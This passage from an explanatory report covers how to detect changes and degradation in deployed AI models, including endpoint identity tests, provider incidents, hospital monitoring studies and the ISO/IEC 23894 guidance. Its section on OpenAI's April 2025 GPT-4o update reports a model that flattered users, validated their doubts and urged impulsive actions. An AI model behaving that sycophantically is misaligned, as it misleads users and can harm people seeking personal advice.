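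Testing a model with a single wording of a question can't show whether it has lost an ability or only changed its behavior. An analyst would have to try other wordings, such as one that tells the model to divide by each small prime in turn. If accuracy recovers, the ability was still there. For a company whose product depends on the original wording, the decline is real either way. The company can rewrite its prompt if only the behavior has changed, but it may need another model if the ability is gone. As Chauvin and colleagues note, Chen and colleagues were openly comparing different versions, so the dispute is not about unannounced drift.

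### Testing whether an endpoint serves the same model

A customer may only want to know whether the provider has changed something. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test:

1. Send 25 prompts to the endpoint, about ten times each, and collect answers of up to 50 tokens.
2. Collect the same number of answers from a reference. This can be the original model, if its developer has published the weights (the numbers that define it), or the same endpoint at an earlier date.
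3. Measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. Use these similarities to compute the maximum mean discrepancy and a p-value.

In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting an alteration such as a hidden watermark or quantization. Quantization saves money by storing a model's weights less precisely. In the summer of 2024, the researchers audited 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models, and the test flagged 11 as different from the weights that Meta had published. At the simulations' 5% false-positive rate, it would wrongly flag one or two of 31 unaltered endpoints on average, so most of the 11 differences were probably real.

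Each audit cost less than a dollar, but Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly audits of one endpoint would cost $146 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $0.14 for their own method. They send the letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the model's most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between requests, so they compare the averages with a permutation test. The main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

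The team monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were to models with published weights, which a customer might expect to be the most stable. The team could not confirm the changes. Two of the providers it asked did not reply, and two declined to give details.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes in a model using only the text of its replies. They look for prompts on which the model's top two tokens have tied scores, so that even at the lowest temperature it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. The replies to such prompts are extremely sensitive to small changes in the model. If an update raises one of the two scores by 0.01, the even odds between the tokens become 1.01 to 1 at a temperature of 1. At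 a temperature of 0.001, they become e¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1, and the model in effect always gives the same token.

The monitor sends five such prompts three times each. If nothing has changed, the three replies to any one prompt will agree by chance 25% of the time, but this will happen for all five prompts only 0.1% of the time. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes that lasted at least four days. The provider Together AI had announced one of them, in which it replaced a 7-billion-parameter model with an entirely different 14-billion-parameter one. The other seven have no such direct confirmation.

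As with other drift alarms, a positive result from any of these tests doesn't necessarily mean that anything has become worse, and it doesn't prove that the provider has swapped the model. Providers often add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text, and they may adjust the sampling settings. *CertClaim* (2026) warns that several identity tests would mistake such a change by an honest provider for a substitution.

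Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, try to avoid this by comparing which software tools a model chooses instead of what it writes. Their test detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models but wrongly flagged 7% of cases in which the provider had only added a system prompt. However, *CertClaim* points out that system prompts and sampling settings can also affect the choice of tools.

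A change may also affect only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers providers that send a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, a practice that no single answer can reveal. Faults can also affect only some requests, as Anthropic's customers found in 2025.

### Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. The company changed the system prompt that night and on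 Monday began rolling back to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. The trial was a poor substitute because it relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI had also used those ratings as an extra training signal for the update, and it suspects this contributed to the sycophancy. The trial therefore favored the same tendency that training may have strengthened. A monitor that tracked only user approval would have had the same weakness.

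Anthropic's quality faults in August and September 2025 were harder to recognize. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs in the software that serves the company's Claude models. From 5 August, some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer texts. Later that month, a faulty configuration caused stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and a change to the code that picks tokens exposed a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most probable token.

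The first signal came from users in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and did not open an investigation until late August. Willison observes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. After OpenAI's Codex team looked into similar complaints about its programming agent, Tibo's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reported shifts in behavior and several smaller faults, but no single large cause.

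Anthropic gives several reasons why its checks failed. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the reports did not indicate a single cause.

The routing fault was even harder to detect because it at first affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. Suppose the model normally scores 80% on a 1,000-question evaluation, and misrouted requests score 40%. The fault would lower the overall score by 0.3 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of 1.3 points. Detecting such a drop reliably would take nearly 100,000 questions. A test that sends 15 requests a day to the endpoint would have an 89% chance of missing the faulty servers on any given day. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic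 made the fault much more common, and two days later it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. At that rate, the score in this example would fall by 6.4 points, but an evaluation could measure the drop only if its questions passed through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) gives a comparable account of problems with the company's programming tool. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. A separate bug made the tool discard its earlier reasoning at every turn in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The company also added an instruction for the model to keep its answers short. Users again reported the decline, and at first neither the company's evaluations nor its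 internal use reproduced the problems. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing, but when engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

| Change | Began | Fixed or reversed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 days |
| Misrouted Claude requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September, with full rollout later | 30 days or more |
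| Stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
| Discarded tokens | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9 to 18 days |
| Less reasoning in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Discarded reasoning in Claude Code | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

Customers do not always get this much detail. OpenAI's status-page notice *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected services on 27 October but gave no cause when first posted.

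In all seven cases in the table, the provider changed the model, its settings or the software around it, so none was drift in the strict sense. A monitor that tracked only what people asked would have missed them. Tests of the model alone can also miss such changes. The 2026 faults made Claude Code perform worse but did not affect Anthropic's API, so a customer who tested the API would have found no change.

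Drift in how people used ChatGPT played a part in the OpenAI incident. OpenAI reports that people had started to use it for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. This change did not make the model sycophantic, but it probably made sycophancy more harmful. The company's evaluations had not kept up with the change in use.

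## How early hospital monitoring detects harm

Users noticed several of the faults at OpenAI and Anthropic before the companies' own checks did. In a hospital, waiting for people to notice a fault can mean that a patient is injured. Whether an alarm is early depends on what it comes before, and five moments matter:

1. **Change.** Something alters the data, such as a new blood test, a different group of patients or a broken data feed.
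2. **Rise in errors.** The model starts to make more mistakes.
3. **Injury.** Staff act on a mistake, or fail to act because of one, and a patient is worse off.
4. **Alarm.** A monitor or a person reports a problem.
5. **Response.** The hospital repairs the model, corrects the data or stops using the predictions.

Earlier sections used "detection delay" to mean the time from the change to the alarm. But monitoring protects a patient only if the hospital responds before the injury occurs.

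### A worked timeline

Suppose a model predicts complications for 10 patients a day, and the hospital learns each outcome 14 days later. A laboratory switches to a new blood test, and the model's error rate jumps from 10% to 20%. The CUSUM described earlier needs about 156 labelled cases to detect such a rise. Labels for patients seen after the switch start arriving on day 14, and collecting 156 of them takes another 16 days, so the alarm comes on about day 30. By then the model has made about 30 more errors than it would have made without the switch.

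The table assumes that only one error in 20 injures a patient and that the hospital takes a week to respond to an alarm.

| Moment | Event | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Change | The laboratory switches to the new test | 0 |
| Rise in errors | The model makes one extra error a day | 0 |
| Injury | The first extra injury occurs, on average | 20 |
| Alarm | The CUSUM reaches its threshold | 30 |
| Response | The hospital stops using the predictions | 37 |

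On these assumptions, there is a 79% chance that the extra errors have injured at least one patient before the alarm. If only one error in 100 causes an injury, the chance is 26%.

A hospital with more patients gets an earlier alarm, but the model makes more errors before it sounds. At 100 patients a day, the 156 labels arrive within two days after the first one, and the alarm sounds on about day 16. By then the model has made about 156 extra errors, 140 of them before the first label arrived. A more sensitive statistical test would hardly help this hospital, because it could only shorten the last two days.

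A signal that needs no labels could help much more. If the new test also leaves a field blank in the patient's record, the hospital can see this on day 1. If responding then takes a week, the smaller hospital would have about 8 extra errors instead of 37, and the chance of an extra injury before the response would fall from 85% to 34%. This benefit depends on whether real changes produce such signals and whether anyone acts on them.

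### Four hospital systems followed for up to two years

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) used past records to follow four AI systems at one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months after deployment. The organization did not change the models, their inputs or their decision thresholds during that time. The table gives AUROC and calibration slope before deployment, in the first six months of use, and later.

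| System | What it predicts | Usual label delay | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 1 to 3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B | Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | 3 to 14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C | A diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 2 to 8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
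| D | An adverse outcome within 30 days of a scan | 7 to 30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In Systems A and B, calibration deteriorated first. System A's calibration slope fell by 0.13 in the first six months, far more than chance would explain, while its AUROC fell by 0.01, which could easily be chance. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have noticed the problem later. Across the four systems, the slope had fallen by an average of 0.08 after three months.

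A slope of 0.71 means the predictions had become too extreme. Kopanitsa also reports an intercept of −0.36 for System A in the later period. If the study fitted the slope and intercept together, about 41% of patients with a predicted risk of 50% went to intensive care, as did about 4% of those with a predicted risk of 2%. The model still ranked patients fairly well, but a ward that used a fixed risk threshold to escalate care would have escalated the wrong number of patients.

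System D, which had the largest total fall in AUROC of the four (0.07), does not fit this order. Its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, while the 95% confidence interval for its calibration slope still included 1. A monitor that checked only the slope would therefore have been slow to detect the decline.

The selection of systems probably affected these results. The study excluded any system that the organization had retrained or given new thresholds, because those changes would have made the comparison less clear. Systems that staff actively maintain may hold up better than these four did.

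### Missing and late inputs as an early warning

Kopanitsa also tracked telemetry (operating data), notably the share of expected inputs missing when the model made its prediction and how late the data arrived. In Systems A and B, the fields most often missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and forms that staff had not yet completed. These gaps appeared before or alongside the decline in calibration.

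Calibration tended to be worse in months when more inputs were missing. An increase of one standard deviation in missing inputs was associated with a drop in the calibration slope of 0.42 standard deviations in System A and 0.38 in System B. Changes in patient demographics had almost no relation to the slope in any system. Monitoring only patient demographics would therefore have given little warning as all four systems got worse.

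A model trained on complete records treats a missing blood result in a fixed way, for example by filling in a normal value. If nurses or laboratories start to enter results later in the day, the model receives more "normal" values for patients who are in fact ill. This mechanism is plausible, but the study reports only associations, and two quantities that both drift steadily for two years will be correlated even if neither affects the other. The main statistical model allows for a steady trend over time, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

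The study also does not show how much time telemetry would save. It reports no lead time in days, alarm threshold or false-alarm rate. Telemetry should save the most time where labels are slowest, but the link with missing inputs was weaker there. In System A, where outcomes arrive within three days, a monitor using labels could have found a months-long decline almost as soon as telemetry did. In System C, where labels take up to eight weeks, the coefficient for missing inputs was 0.24, and the coefficient for late data was small enough to be due to chance. System D's calibration was most closely related to changes in which inputs were available, another kind of telemetry.

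*Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* (George, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that ran for 77 days on live data at MD Anderson Cancer Center in the United States, without clinicians seeing its output. The model predicted which patients would visit the emergency department within 30 days. The researchers divided their checks into leading indicators, which can give an early warning because they are available as soon as the model makes a prediction, and lagging indicators, which require the outcome.

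For about two weeks, the number of predictions dropped sharply and the population stability index rose. An outage in the feed from the hospital's records system had caused both changes, and the team fixed it. They could see the problem in their weekly figures without waiting 30 days for outcomes. Their accuracy rule was slower because it called for an investigation after two consecutive weeks of poor results. If a change damaged the model at the start of a week, the second week of predictions would end on day 14 and the last of its outcomes would arrive on day 44.

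The outage was easy to detect because a count of predictions is enough to reveal a broken feed. The same trial run also showed a slower problem that telemetry did not explain. Average AUROC was 0.76 during the run, compared with 0.80 in the original test. For Hispanic or Latino patients it fell from 0.81 to 0.71, a drop equal to the limit that George and colleagues had set for an alert. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes performance as stable across groups, with AUROC between 0.74 and 0.82, a range that excludes this group's result. The confidence interval for that result ran from 0.66 to 0.76, so the true drop could have been anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.15.

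### Drift that does little measurable damage

An early warning is useful only if it usually precedes real damage, but several hospital studies found drift without much loss of accuracy. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 arrived. Their model was built to detect 14 kinds of abnormality. A test that compared both the images and the model's outputs with earlier data detected the first wave of the pandemic after a delay, but the model's average AUROC hardly changed.

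Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor a model's inputs as well as its performance. In this case, the alarm on the inputs was a good reason to check the model, but not enough reason to switch it off. The model ranked X-rays about as well as before on average, but that average could hide two kinds of harm. First, it covered only 14 abnormalities, and COVID-19 was not among them, so it could not reveal that the model had no category for the new disease. Second, it combined all 14, so it could hide a decline on any one of them. When the researchers artificially altered the mix of hospitals, average scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual abnormalities changed more. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a 2026 paper on chest X-rays, examines what action is justified when different monitoring signals disagree.

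Sample size also limits how early such a test can detect a change. With 500 images, the test by Kore and colleagues never detected an increase in the share of male patients, however large they made it, but with 4,000 images it detected an increase of 40%. A large radiology department may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a Toronto study, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) found stronger links between drift and lost accuracy. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals to train a model to predict death within two weeks, then applied maximum mean discrepancy to the model's outputs. The method detected differences between types of hospital and changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. When that hospital changed its use of BNP, a test for heart failure, AUROC fell by 0.12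 for patients with respiratory diseases and by 0.26 for those with nervous system diseases. But the method found no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test.

How soon monitoring detected a shift depended on the length of the comparison period. Subasri and colleagues found no overall shift when they compared the pandemic as a whole with earlier years. When they used a 14-day window, moved forward one day at a time, they found a shift in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. A hospital that reviewed its data once a year could have missed it.

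The researchers then retrained the model whenever the monitor detected a shift, and report that this improved AUROC by 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic. That figure is probably a misprint. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance, yet the paper reports scores of 0.75 to 0.87 elsewhere for different groups of diagnoses. The researchers simulated the evaluation by replaying records from 2019 and 2020, although the paper calls it prospective. They also seem to have chosen the best retraining settings by comparing results over the same period, which would exaggerate the method's benefit. No clinician used the predictions, so the study cannot show whether earlier retraining would have helped a patient.

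A real decline in a model's performance can be too small to matter. In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trained five models on heart operations in the United Kingdom from 2012 to 2016 and tested them on operations from January 2017 to March 2019. The full data set covered 227,087 adults, of whom 2.76% died in hospital. Every model got worse on a score that combined five measures, with p-values below 0.0001. Those p-values are less impressive than they look, because the researchers calculated them from scores on 1,000 random resamples of the test data for each model, and drawing more resamples would have made them smaller still.

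Dong and colleagues judged whether the decline mattered using net benefit, a score that adds credit for the correct decisions a model would lead to and subtracts a penalty for the wrong ones. They extended the trend to January 2030 for two of the five models.

| Model | Net benefit, start of 2017 | Projected for January 2030 | The researchers' judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, a model built from decision trees | 0.9051 | 0.8962 | Clinically insignificant |
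| Neural network | 0.9035 | 0.8808 | Clinically significant |

So the same operations produced a decline that the researchers would tolerate in one model but not in another. This judgment is weak because it extrapolates a trend from 27 months of data over 13 years, and because the researchers do not say how much decline is acceptable. They recommend that clinicians and data scientists agree on such thresholds before requiring anyone to update a model. All five models were also built for the study, and no hospital was using them to make decisions.

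In a 2022 paper, Vela and colleagues trained four standard types of model on historical data sets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather, and did not retrain them as they aged. Quality declined over time in 91% of the pairings of one model with one data set. People often cite the paper for the claim that 91% of AI models degrade, but the figure is not an estimate of how many hospital systems are failing now or have declined enough to affect a patient.

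### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how long it can take to raise an alarm about a deployed model and respond to it. Epic supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, and its model scores patients' risk of sepsis. In 2021, after many hospitals had adopted the model, outside researchers reported that in routine use it was badly calibrated and did poorly at distinguishing patients who developed sepsis from those who did not. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed coefficients at every hospital, and that Epic released a second version in November 2022, which each hospital trains on its own data.

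The weakness may have had little to do with drift. If a model performs poorly at a hospital from the first day, a monitor that compares each month with the first will not detect the problem. Detecting it requires a comparison with an outside standard, such as the supplier's advertised accuracy. A local test before deployment is therefore as important as any monitoring afterwards.

The response was also slow. Two county emergency departments were still using the first version throughout 2023, more than a year after the first critical reports, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. The model issued an alert at some point in 41% of the 5,433 visits in which a patient had sepsis. That share fell to 14.7% when the researchers counted only alerts within a six-hour window. The median alert came 0 minutes before sepsis began, so half of the alerts gave no advance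 warning.

The second version seems to discriminate better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 in 227,091 hospital stays at four American health systems. It also reports many false alerts and large differences between institutions, and recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

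The model's behavior in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic is a better test of how quickly hospitals notice a sudden change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the model's first version, with at most one per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' counts by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

| Week, counted from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
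|---|---|---|---|
| Days −7 to −1 | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| Days 0 to 6 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Days 7 to 13 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Days 14 to 20 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Days 21 to 27 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Days 28 to 34 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

Patient numbers fell by 35% and alerts rose by 43% between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the week that began about three weeks after it. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

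A simple monitor might have raised the alarm about a week sooner. An average hospital in the group had about 286 patients in the week from day 14. At the usual rate of 9%, it would expect 26 alerts a day, usually give or take about 5 by chance, but it averaged 43. This calculation treats patients as independent, although someone who sets off an alert today is likely to do so again tomorrow, and smaller hospitals varied more than large ones. The choice of measure would also have mattered, because in the week from day 7 the share of patients with an alert had already begun to rise, while the total number of alerts looked normal because the wards were emptying.

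Neither the nurses nor such a monitor could have determined whether the model was making more mistakes. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but they point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and a higher share of alerts may have been correct. Even correct alerts can overwhelm a ward that has no one free to answer them, so the pause may have been sensible either way. But during the pause, the model could not alert staff to patients who did have sepsis.

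### A simulated monitoring service for chest X-rays

Hospitals that buy AI from several suppliers may prefer one service that monitors all of it. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested such a service at two National Health Service trusts in the United Kingdom. Each trust processed its own images and shared only summary figures. The service monitored two commercial products that read chest X-rays, and results appeared on a dashboard about 20 seconds after an image arrived.

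The researchers simulated deployment by running 898 old X-rays through the products at the first trust and 564 at the second, and no patient's care depended on the results. The service belongs to the company Newton's Tree, and some of the paper's authors work there. The researchers did not add artificial drift or compare the products' findings with confirmed diagnoses, so they could not measure a detection rate or delay.

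The first of the service's three checks looked for unusual images and flagged 78 of the 898 at the first trust. The researchers report that 90% of the flagged images had quality problems, such as a badly positioned patient. However, they had set the threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of scores from the same images, and a threshold set this way would flag a little under 10% of almost any collection.

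Second, the researchers used a CUSUM chart for each type of finding to test whether a product had begun to report it much more or less often than expected, given the patients' age and sex. The charts raised four alarms across the two products. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts, so some or all of the four alarms could be due to chance.

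The third check was whether human readers became more likely to accept the AI's findings over ten sessions in three months. Agreement stayed level at the first trust but, according to the fitted model, rose from about 71% to 83% at the second. Readers there may have started to trust the AI too much, which would make its errors more dangerous, or they may have learned when it was right. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which happened without knowing the correct answers. No individual reader's record crossed the alarm limits the researchers had set.

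The most practical lesson concerns how long to keep monitoring data. The researchers accidentally lost the results of the first two checks at the second trust because the service kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days and they extracted it too late. In the timeline at the start of this section, the alarm comes on day 30, just as a 30-day limit would begin to delete the records from the day of the change, which an investigator needs to find the cause.

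### Whether monitoring prevents injury

No prospective study appears to show that monitoring an AI model reduced injuries to patients. The best evidence for this is a review by El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. They searched four databases up to 28 February 2026, screened 628 records and found 18 eligible studies of clinical AI after development. Only a few of these monitored a system in live use. Trials of AI tools are becoming common, but the reviewers describe comparable evidence for monitoring systems and responses as "largely absent". They did not search preprints, regulators' databases or hospitals' internal reports, so an unpublished success could exist.

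Some of the 18 studies describe hospitals that acted on what they found. In one, staff changed the rules that routed images to an AI product and eventually replaced a model. In another, consultants gave cases a second reading, and the team tracked those the AI had missed. These steps may well have protected patients, but without a comparison group nobody can say how many, or whether staff would have found the same faults without formal monitoring.

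Hospitals cannot use a model's accuracy to measure injuries to patients, because a useful model changes the outcomes that later serve as its labels. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model can keep good discrimination after deployment while harming patients, and that in some situations a drop in discrimination is a sign that the model is helping them.

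The evidence is therefore much stronger for some claims about hospital monitoring than for others.

| Claim | Strength of evidence | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects drift and data faults | Moderate | Kore and colleagues and Subasri and colleagues detected real shifts in past records, and George and colleagues detected a real outage on live data | Little information on false alarms in routine use |
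| Monitoring detects a rise in errors early | Limited | Kopanitsa found that missing and late inputs increased before calibration declined, or alongside it | One organization, associations only, and no measured lead time |
| Monitoring prevents injury | No direct evidence | El Arab and colleagues found almost no trials of monitoring | Nobody has compared injuries with and without it |

Monitoring may prevent injuries despite the lack of evidence that it does. A trial large enough to find out would be expensive. The hospital from the start of this section has 10 patients a day, a 10% error rate and one injury for every 20 errors, so its model's ordinary errors injure about 18 patients a year. Suppose that in any year a quarter of such hospitals suffer a change that doubles the error rate, and that staff take six months to notice it without a monitor but respond in 30 days with one. Monitoring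 would then prevent about 7 or 8 injuries at each affected hospital, but fewer than 2 per hospital on average across all the monitored hospitals. A trial would need roughly 120 hospitals in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even if the hospitals were otherwise identical.

Researchers should still be able to recruit an unmonitored group, because many hospitals do little monitoring. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of American hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, most of them without continuous drift detection.

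A smaller trial could measure the time from a change to the response instead of counting injuries. Researchers could insert the same data fault into a silent copy of the model at each hospital, give half the hospitals a monitor, and record how long staff took to find the fault and how long they took to decide what to do. Every hospital would contribute a result, instead of only the quarter that had a harmful change. Hospitals can control both delays, but the trial would not show how many injuries a faster response prevents.

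## What ISO/IEC 23894 and related frameworks ask for

ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), is the main international standard on managing AI risk. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it jointly. It recommends that organizations keep collecting information about an AI system after deployment and use it to reassess the risks. But it does not mention data drift or stress tests, and it sets no metric, threshold or interval for monitoring, so each organization has to choose its own.

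### Guidance built on ISO 31000

ISO/IEC 23894 extends ISO's *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), known as ISO 31000, which covers risks of every kind. The two share a clause structure. Where ISO/IEC 23894 adds nothing on a subject, its clause is a single sentence referring the reader to ISO 31000, so an organization needs both documents. They contain recommendations rather than requirements.

ISO 31000 uses "risk" for any deviation from an objective, good or bad, while some other standards use it only for possible harm. ISO/IEC warn that this difference often causes confusion. Under the broader definition, even label shift that makes a model more accurate involves risk. An organization also has to state an objective before it can identify the risks related to it.

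The standard has spread without changes to its text. Standards bodies in 34 countries had to adopt the European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), by August 2024, but this obligation does not require companies to follow the guidance. Azerbaijan's standards institute has posted a complete translation, AZSTAND's *İnformasiya texnologiyaları* (2024). The approval date is blank in the posted copy, so it may be a draft, but it is labeled as identical to the international edition.

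The first edition of ISO/IEC 23894 was published in February 2023, and ISO's catalogue showed no revision as of June 2026. According to ISO, a separate document on the risks of generative AI had reached the committee-draft stage by then.

### Where drift fits in

The standard comes closest to describing drift in a principle called "Dynamic". Risks can appear, change or disappear as an organization's circumstances change, and the organization should detect such changes and respond in time. According to the standard, this matters especially for AI because AI systems themselves change, for instance through continuous learning, and because customers' expectations and the law can change quickly.

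None of these three reasons describes a fixed model whose data change, which is the usual case in research on drift. The lender's model does not learn after deployment, yet its accuracy falls by 12 percentage points when living costs rise. The general principle covers this case because living costs are part of the lender's circumstances, but a manager who read only the three reasons might conclude that a fixed model needs little attention.

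**Risk criteria**, such as a tolerance for harmful drift, are the standards by which an organization judges whether a risk is significant. Clause 6.3.4 in the Azerbaijani edition recommends taking reasonable steps to understand the uncertainty in every part of a system, including its data and the work of the people who label the data. It also recommends checking that measurement methods are still effective and suitable, which would apply to drift detectors as well as accuracy tests. The clause adds nothing to ISO 31000 on time-related factors, so organizations get no advice on label delay or on how long a rise in errors may last before it counts as significant.

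**Risk identification** means listing the possible sources of risk, the events they could cause, the existing controls and the consequences. AZSTAND's text suggests looking for possible events in field trials, simulations, expert interviews and incident reports on similar systems. A stress test could be one of these simulations, but the text never uses the term. The closest passage is in Annex A, which recommends considering how well a system works with invalid inputs or in stressful conditions.

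Annex B lists sources of risk. The word "drift" appears there once, in a list of hardware faults, and refers to electronic oscillators. However, several of the changes described in earlier sections roughly match risk sources in the annex.

| Change | Nearest entry in Annex B |
|---|---|
| The mix of a lender's applicants changes | Data that do not represent the area of use (B.5) |
| Living costs rise and more borrowers default | An environment too complex for designers to foresee every situation (B.2) |
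| A failed table join fills in zeros | Problems in collecting data, which are hard to detect and diagnose (B.5) |
| A hospital applies its suicide-risk model to a broader group of patients | Use in a context that the designers did not intend (B.7) |
| A provider releases an update that makes answers worse | Inadequate testing of new versions (B.7) |

The match for living costs is the weakest, because entry B.2 concerns situations that designers failed to foresee, and the lender's designers may have described the relation between income and default correctly at the time. An organization that used the annex as a checklist could therefore overlook concept drift. The standard does not present the annex as complete and recommends it mainly as a starting point for organizations doing their first assessment.

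Clause 6.4.3.3 recommends estimating the likelihood of an identified risk only where the estimate would help in choosing a response, and warns against relying on probabilities that nobody can calculate well. This is sensible advice for drift, because the lender cannot reliably estimate the chance that its borrowers' behavior will change next year, though it can estimate what the extra errors would cost.

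**Risk treatment** is the standard's term for acting on a risk. Clause 6.5.2 lists seven options: avoid the risk, take or increase it to pursue an opportunity, remove its source, change its likelihood, change its consequences, share it through contracts or insurance, or knowingly accept it. Monitoring is a way to change the consequences. For example, it can shorten how long a bank relies on a fraud model that no longer works because fraudsters have changed their methods, though it can't stop them from changing. If the available options do not reduce the harm enough, the organization should weigh the remaining risk against the benefits of using the system.

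Clause 6.5.3 then recommends verifying that each treatment works and recording the result. An operator could test a monitor by injecting a known change, as described earlier. The clause does not specify a test, so an organization could also decide that it is enough to confirm the monitor is switched on.

### The clause on monitoring

Clause 6.6 of ISO/IEC 23894, "Monitoring and review", is a single sentence in AZSTAND's edition, and it applies clause 6.6 of ISO 31000. The contents page of the English edition is consistent with this, because 6.5.3, 6.6 and 6.7 all begin on page 16.

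The corresponding clause of ISO 31000 is mainly about the risk-management process rather than the data a model receives. According to CERM Academy, the clause is meant to assure and improve the quality and effectiveness of that process and its outcomes. A bank might review its list of AI risks every year, confirm who is responsible for each, and believe it had followed the clause without checking any of its models' predictions.

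The advice closest to model monitoring appears in clause 6.7, under the heading of recording and reporting. It amounts to four steps:

1. Collect and verify information about the system during and after deployment, and review public information about similar systems.
2. Assess whether this information reveals a new risk, or makes a previously accepted risk unacceptable.
3. If it does, review the earlier risk assessment and the existing controls.
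4. Record the results in a way that allows people to trace each risk through the whole process.

These steps could cover every signal discussed so far, from missing inputs to outcomes that arrive months later. But an organization that collected only customer complaints could also argue that it had followed the first step, since complaints are information about a system after deployment.

The records should include a description of the system and its intended use, the method of assessment, who carried it out and when, and how far the organization met its objectives. These are enough to show that someone assessed the risk, but an investigator trying to date a sudden rise in errors would also need the model version, the reference data and the monitor's past readings, none of which is on the list. The clause also sets no minimum period for keeping records, so it would allow the 30-day limit that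 made Luis and colleagues lose part of their results.

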